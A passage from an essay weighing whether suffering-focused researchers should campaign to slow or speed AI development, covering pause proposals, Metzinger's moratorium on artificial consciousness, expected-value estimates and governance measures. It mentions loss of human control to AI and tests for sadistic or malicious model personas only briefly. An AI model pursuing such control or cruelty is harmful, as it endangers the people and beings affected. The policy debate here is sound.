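The strongest reply to the case for quiet support is that the AI safety community doesn't agree on what it wants. Even supporters of a slowdown differ widely. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter wants a blanket ban on new models and puts the probability of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if the research community carries on roughly as it has. Another would prefer a delay of more than 25 years, and one of the plan's authors concedes that a longer stop might be even better than the plan. The first commenter also wants governments to stop researchers from sharing discoveries, which is almost the opposite of the transparency the plan proposes.

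Some people think the companies' restraint is far too weak. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi writes that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence if nobody has a good plan even for an aligned one. An Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI resigned and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

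Others who take the dangers of AI seriously have argued against slowing down. Belrose thinks a pause would make alignment research worse, and Bostrom's calculations mostly favour fairly fast development. Grace lists further objections, including that AI could reduce other existential risks by more than the risk it adds, and that safety-minded people do more good by working inside the companies than by obstructing them.

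Some effective altruists also have moral objections to delaying AI. They argue that the usual case for delay treats an AI takeover like an asteroid strike that ends all complex life, even though an AI civilisation might carry on and contain minds whose lives matter just as much. They add that delay would make people alive today wait longer for cures. The first objection has less force against a suffering-focused case for delay, which doesn't depend on a preference for the human species, but that case would still need evidence that delay reduces suffering.

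The most powerful opponents of a slowdown are mostly outside the safety community. UA.News reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman, and that President Trump has been sceptical. Suffering-focused researchers depend less on these opponents than on safety researchers, though a hostile government could still block precautions.

A group could lose goodwill overall by endorsing a slowdown in AI development, even if most of its allies favour one. Suppose 70% of its allies want a slowdown and 30% oppose one. The group would lose goodwill if the opponents minded the endorsement more than about 2.3 times as much as the supporters appreciated it. Allies' roles matter too, because one engineer who can add a test to a company's training process may help the group more than a hundred sympathetic forum readers.

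The AI Futures Project's plan is for several companies in several countries to have similar AI capabilities, which would make it harder for anyone to seize control. But the foundation's staff, answering comments under *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, hoped to reduce s-risks by making the future less divided among competing powers, since conflict between AI systems is one of their main concerns. Someone who shares that concern could welcome the plan's delay and transparency but object to spreading the most advanced AI so widely.

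These disagreements are a good reason not to join a faction, and especially not to endorse a complete plan for the sake of good relations. They are a weaker reason to stay silent about measures that several sides support. Amodei and Kaplan both want independent experts to work inside AI companies, and Altman backs giving outside evaluators access to AI systems. Many people who reject a pause could also accept such measures, and suffering-focused researchers could support them without first working out whether slowing AI development would reduce suffering.

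## Whether the reasons fit together

Suffering-focused researchers have several reasons for staying out of campaigns over AI's speed, and these reasons can conflict even if each makes sense alone. A researcher who says "I'm holding back out of respect for your values" seems to imply that they would otherwise want to act, which is hard to reconcile with "I don't know whether slowing AI would help." The same researchers also recommend measures that would probably slow AI down, and they stand aside while developers race.

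### Uncertainty and cooperation

In a trade, each side gives something up. A group that can't tell whether slower AI would mean less suffering gives up nothing, as far as it can tell, when it decides not to campaign for a slowdown. So it seems to have nothing to offer people who want AI sooner, and if it calls its restraint cooperative, it is claiming credit for a concession when it was only undecided.

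The best argument that the two reasons fit together is that they don't have to apply to the same person at the same time. Imagine a hiker who doesn't know whether crossing a farmer's field would save time, and who also thinks it's wrong to trample crops. While she is unsure about the route, her concern for the crops hardly affects her decision. If a map shows that the field is a short cut, that concern becomes her only reason to go round. Similarly, not knowing whether faster or slower AI development would reduce suffering may be enough to keep most suffering-focused researchers from campaigning for either, while the wish to cooperate with others restrains those who think they know the answer. A group needs both reasons because its members disagree and some will change their minds.

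A group that is unsure whether a delay would reduce suffering can also lose a useful option by promising never to campaign for one. In the earlier example, a delay had a 60% chance of preventing 1 unit of suffering and a 40% chance of adding 1.45. Suppose the group becomes influential enough to raise the chance of a delay by 1 in 50, and a campaign would replace other work that prevents 0.01 units. If research showed that the delay would help, the campaign would prevent 0.02 units, twice as much as the other work. The promise therefore gives up a 60% chance of preventing an extra 0.01 units, a small loss of 0.006 units on average. If the group could raise the chance of a delay by only 1 in 1,000, the campaign would prevent at most 0.001 units, less than the other work. The promise would then give up nothing, and the group shouldn't present it as a sacrifice.

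Uncertainty can make cooperation easier. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor argues that people who are unsure about their values have no incentive to benefit one view at the expense of others. They could all agree to work on whatever suits the common moral positions, weighted by how likely people would be to adopt each one after long reflection. Researchers who don't know what they will conclude about AI's speed are in a similar situation. They can agree on fair rules for the dispute, such as a ban on sabotage, before anyone knows whom the rules will favour.

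The reasons are consistent, but even with this reply they don't restrain everyone equally. Cooperation restrains people who are confident that faster AI would reduce suffering, but it hardly restrains those who are confident that slower AI would, because many potential allies now want a slowdown. The main reason left for people who favour slower AI not to push for it is that their effort might do more good elsewhere. Tomasik, who leans towards slower technology, is close to this position.

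### Measures that slow AI anyway

Some of the researchers' own recommendations would probably affect how fast AI develops. Tomasik wanted to ease the arms race between AI developers, and Gloor favours buying "more time to think". Stronger governance often means developers have to wait for approval. A critic could fairly ask how these recommendations differ from advocating a slowdown.

One difference is what people are trying to achieve. You can check this by asking whether they would still want a measure if it didn't change the pace of AI. People who want developers to test models for sadism would, because the test would be useful even if it took no time, but a general pause would be pointless if it delayed nothing.

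Gloor's advice to buy time seems to fail this check, but it can also mean postponing one decision rather than AI itself. For example, Gloor's plan to start with an AI that only stabilises the world would let people think for longer before giving any AI a full set of human values, and AI wouldn't have to arrive later.

However, good intentions don't resolve the doubt about speed, because that doubt is about effects. If nobody knows whether a ten-year delay would increase suffering, it makes no difference whether campaigners intended the delay or caused it by accident. The size of the delay relative to the good the measure does directly does matter.

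Suppose a measure prevents 0.3 units of suffering directly and also causes a tenth of the delay in the earlier example. That much delay changes suffering by between −0.1 and +0.145 units, so the measure still prevents at least 0.155. If it caused the entire delay, it would change suffering by between −1.3 and +1.15 units in total, and nobody could say whether to support it. On these numbers, the measure is clearly good as long as it causes less than about a fifth of the delay.

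Side effects can also make AI arrive sooner. Tomasik notes that better forecasting and public decision-making would indirectly speed up technology, and that popular science may draw more people into technical fields. Research on malicious personas could have a similar effect, since a company that knows how to stop a chatbot from turning malicious can release it earlier. Nobody who works on AI can entirely avoid affecting its speed, so the most they can do is avoid making speed their main way of influencing it.

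### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed ban is a hard case because its aim is narrow but its effects could be very broad. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. Governments could repeal the ban earlier or extend it, depending on what scientists learn. In the meantime, he wants more research on what suffering is and how it could arise in machines.

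Metzinger fears a second "explosion" of suffering, the first being the evolution of animals with complex nervous systems. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to machines, so nobody can calculate the risk. He thinks it is unethical to take an incalculable risk that could be so large and irreversible. He also assumes that reducing suffering takes priority over increasing happiness, and cites Vinding's book as an introduction to this view.

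The idea comes partly from a suffering-focused organisation. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) traces it to a 2015 Effective Altruism Foundation policy paper that Metzinger co-wrote. So suffering-focused people have proposed banning one kind of AI research, even though they have mostly avoided campaigning over AI as a whole.

Metzinger lists four things a system needs in order to suffer:

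- It has conscious experiences.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It has states that it wants to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real, and can't step back and see them as representations in its own mind.

If any one of these is missing, the system can't suffer. Scientists might therefore be able to replace the general ban with narrower rules, for example by allowing conscious systems that have no sense of self. Until they know more, Metzinger would rule out deliberately creating artificial selves.

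Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, rejects the argument as a category error because it moves from animals that we know can suffer to machines that nobody has built. But Krzanowski takes Metzinger to believe that any conscious machine would suffer, which the four conditions contradict. Metzinger only needs the weaker claim that nobody can rule out suffering. Krzanowski rightly calls this claim speculative but still accepts the proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

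A more practical objection is that the ban could stop the wrong research. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, point out that companies might create conscious systems by accident while trying to make AI more capable. For example, the designers of an AI architecture called Perceiver unintentionally included elements of a "global workspace", a structure that one leading theory links to consciousness. If scientists knew what consciousness requires, companies could leave it out.

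Butlin and Lappas would therefore allow the research under strict conditions. Organisations should build possibly conscious systems only if doing so significantly helps to protect such systems or to understand the risks, and only if they have effective ways to minimise suffering. The organisations should also work in small steps, consult outside experts, and keep dangerous details from people who might mistreat the systems.

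Even careful research could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) explains that researchers may have to run potentially harmful tests on a system before they can learn that it needed protection. Metzinger also recognises this danger, and reports Vinding's warning that malevolent people could use a better understanding of suffering to cause more of it.

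If companies can create conscious AI by accident, the words "knowingly risks" could cover a great deal of AI development. In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade at 25% or more. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts on what kind of system would be the first digital mind, meaning a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median probability was 50% for a machine learning system and 20% for no digital mind ever existing. A company that takes these estimates seriously knows that it risks creating conscious AI.

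On a broad reading, the moratorium could therefore stop most advanced AI development until 2050, ten years longer than the AI Futures Project wants to hold back superintelligence. If it bans only deliberate attempts to build conscious machines, it would affect a small part of the field. Under either reading, the moratorium is targeted work in its aim, because Metzinger would still want it if AI without consciousness kept advancing at full speed. But the broad version would have much the same effects as a general pause, so anyone who doubts that a pause would reduce suffering should have similar doubts about it. They could still support it if they thought the artificial suffering it prevented would outweigh any harm from the delay.

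The table applies both tests, what people want and how much they would slow down, to several measures.

| Measure | Would supporters want it if AI's pace stayed the same? | What it would slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing models for sadism before release | Yes | Some releases, usually briefly |
| Banning deliberate attempts to build conscious AI | Yes | A small part of AI research |
| Banning all research that knowingly risks conscious AI | Yes | Possibly most advanced AI |
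| Ending a race between developers | Probably, if developers took fewer risks | Probably most advanced AI |
| A general pause | No | All the most advanced AI |

A ban on detailed simulations of human brains would be easier to keep narrow, because it would hardly affect the chatbots and agents that companies sell today. It would also cover the systems that the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* considered most likely to be capable of experience in principle. They gave brain simulations a median probability of 88%, compared with 70% for machine learning systems, but only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds.

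*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests similarly specific rules. Governments could ban attempts to simulate living people without their consent, or require that sentient digital minds be able to say they want to leave their situation. These rules wouldn't depend on how fast AI advances.

Such narrow restrictions might also be popular. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, 61.5% of American adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI in 2023, up from 57.7% in 2021. Companies would have little reason to object if unconscious systems worked just as well. But *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could get the practical benefits of pain without suffering. Metzinger also worries that suffering could become commercially attractive if it helped machines learn faster. If suffering did make machines more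 useful, even a narrow ban could slow AI considerably and meet strong resistance.

### Suffering-focused AI governance

In 2026, the Center for Reducing Suffering launched a broader programme called suffering-focused AI governance to find out how the laws, institutions and norms that shape AI could reduce suffering most effectively. The programme covers areas ranging from warfare to the treatment of animals and AI systems. The center compares these areas by how important they are, how solvable their problems are, and how little attention they get.

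As part of the programme, the center examines proposals that other people make for other reasons, such as national security or preventing extinction. It looks at whether a proposal would also reduce suffering, and how lawmakers could change it to reduce more. This is sensible for a small group, because improving a bill that already has support usually takes less effort than getting a new one passed.

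But a pause is now one of the most prominent of those proposals. It would be odd for the Center for Reducing Suffering to examine every major idea in AI governance except the one that could have the largest effect. The center wants people to be ready to act more directly on AI if necessary, but it hasn't said what would make this necessary. Its planned working group on AI governance would be a natural place to work that out.

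The researchers could begin with the terms of a pause, which are easier to judge than its overall effect. They might conclude, for instance, that any pause should cover military projects, without deciding whether a pause is a good idea. If the programme succeeds, though, governments may ask whether to adopt a particular pause, and advice on its terms won't fully answer that. The Center for Reducing Suffering has argued that being nonpartisan means not joining a political tribe, rather than being reluctant to take strong stances, so it could answer the question without abandoning its principles.

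Changing the speed of AI development also wouldn't address every kind of risk the programme covers. Leighton and Veldran distinguish between people misusing AI, uncontrolled AI with the wrong goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. An AI of the last kind might preserve a society's indifference to animals for as long as the AI lasts. A delay would reduce this risk only if people became less indifferent in the meantime.

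### Standing aside during a race

When developers are racing, people who stay out of the debate leave the outcome to those who take part. A suffering-focused researcher can't easily excuse this by saying that the developers are the ones building the dangerous systems. Many suffering-focused people are consequentialists, and under most forms of consequentialism failing to prevent suffering is as bad as causing it.

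Gloor distinguishes s-risks "by action", where human activity creates vast suffering, from s-risks "by omission", where humanity fails to prevent suffering that would have happened anyway. Gloor thinks the first kind is more plausible. Vast suffering caused by an AI would be an s-risk by action for humanity as a whole, but individual researchers who had stood aside would still have to ask whether they could have prevented it.

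People who aren't consequentialists can reasonably hold developers more responsible than bystanders. Metzinger, for example, distinguishes between risks that people accept voluntarily and risks they impose on beings who might not accept them, such as future conscious machines. His distinction is a good reason to blame careless developers, but it isn't evidence that a pause would reduce suffering.

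The best reply is that standing aside isn't neutral but makes very little difference when a group has so little influence. The group can then choose other work based on where its effort does the most good, without claiming to be neutral. This reply no longer works if the group becomes influential.

Some people want AI development to pause until developers show that it is safe. This fits Metzinger's principle that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. The reasoning works well for artificial consciousness, because people could probably get most of what they want from AI without creating machines that suffer. It is less decisive for AI in general, because a pause also creates risks that nobody can calculate, such as giving careless developers the lead.

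Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are simply because they are that way, may also affect researchers who stand aside. To check for it, they can imagine that the United States and China had already agreed to delay superintelligence until 2040, and that AI companies were lobbying to end the agreement. Researchers who would also stay out of that dispute are being consistent. Those who would defend the agreement apparently prefer slower AI, and need to explain why they don't campaign for it now.

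Suffering-focused researchers might have a good reason to defend an existing agreement on the pace of AI development without pushing for a new one. Defending an agreement could take much less effort than creating one, and ending it could start an especially hostile race. But preserving the current speed isn't a good reason in itself, particularly when that speed keeps changing. Gloor and Tomasik would probably want to defend such an agreement, given what they have written about arms races.

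Standing aside also becomes harder to justify as powerful AI gets closer. Some effective altruists argue that preventing extinction gives wiser people the chance to decide later what to do about suffering. Gloor replies that if wise and careful people are in charge, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before compassionate people have any control. A researcher who plans to take a side once the evidence is clearer faces the same danger, because the AI race might end first.

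In 2018, Gloor expected people with different values to agree on many priorities, including buying time, at least until short timelines put the AI safety community under strong pressure. That pressure is much greater now, so suffering-focused researchers can't assume a plan that suits everyone else will also protect against the outcomes they fear most.

### When to take a side

The position is most defensible as a default with exceptions. Under this version, suffering-focused researchers don't campaign to speed up or slow down AI in general, because they don't know whether either would reduce suffering and they usually have better uses for their time. They support measures against specific dangers even if these slow AI somewhat, and they openly admit that they are unsure about other changes in speed. They don't claim that speed is unimportant or that silence is neutral.

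They should campaign for or against a particular change in speed when three conditions hold:

- **The direction is reasonably clear.** They can describe how this particular proposal would affect the worst outcomes, and its effect has the same sign across the estimates they consider reasonable. A general feeling that AI is moving too fast isn't enough.
- **The campaign is worth the effort.** If a delay would prevent 1 unit of suffering and other work would prevent 0.01, the campaign has to raise the chance of the delay by more than 1 in 100.
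- **They can campaign fairly.** They don't deceive or sabotage anyone, and they have considered what the change would do to people with other values, including those who hope that AI will cure them.

A close deadline weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI development or slow it down. If they don't know whether a delay would increase suffering, they still won't know when AI is a year away. But they may have to decide on weaker evidence if they won't get another chance.

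The second condition is easy to meet when acting takes almost no effort. For example, if an official asks a researcher about a draft treaty, it may be worth answering even if the researcher is only moderately confident. Modest support for allies who want a slowdown doesn't have to meet all three conditions, because it isn't a campaign.

All three conditions could hold if testers found a strong tendency towards cruelty in the leading models, knew of a fix that would take about six months, and had a realistic chance of getting every leading developer to wait. Researchers would then know what the delay was for and when it should end. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Butlin and Lappas recommend that organisations that come to believe they have accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause their work and not deploy it.

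Researchers should be equally ready to oppose a pause. If a government planned to stop civilian AI companies while its military kept developing AI in secret, someone who has spent years studying threats between AI systems would have good reason to campaign against that plan.
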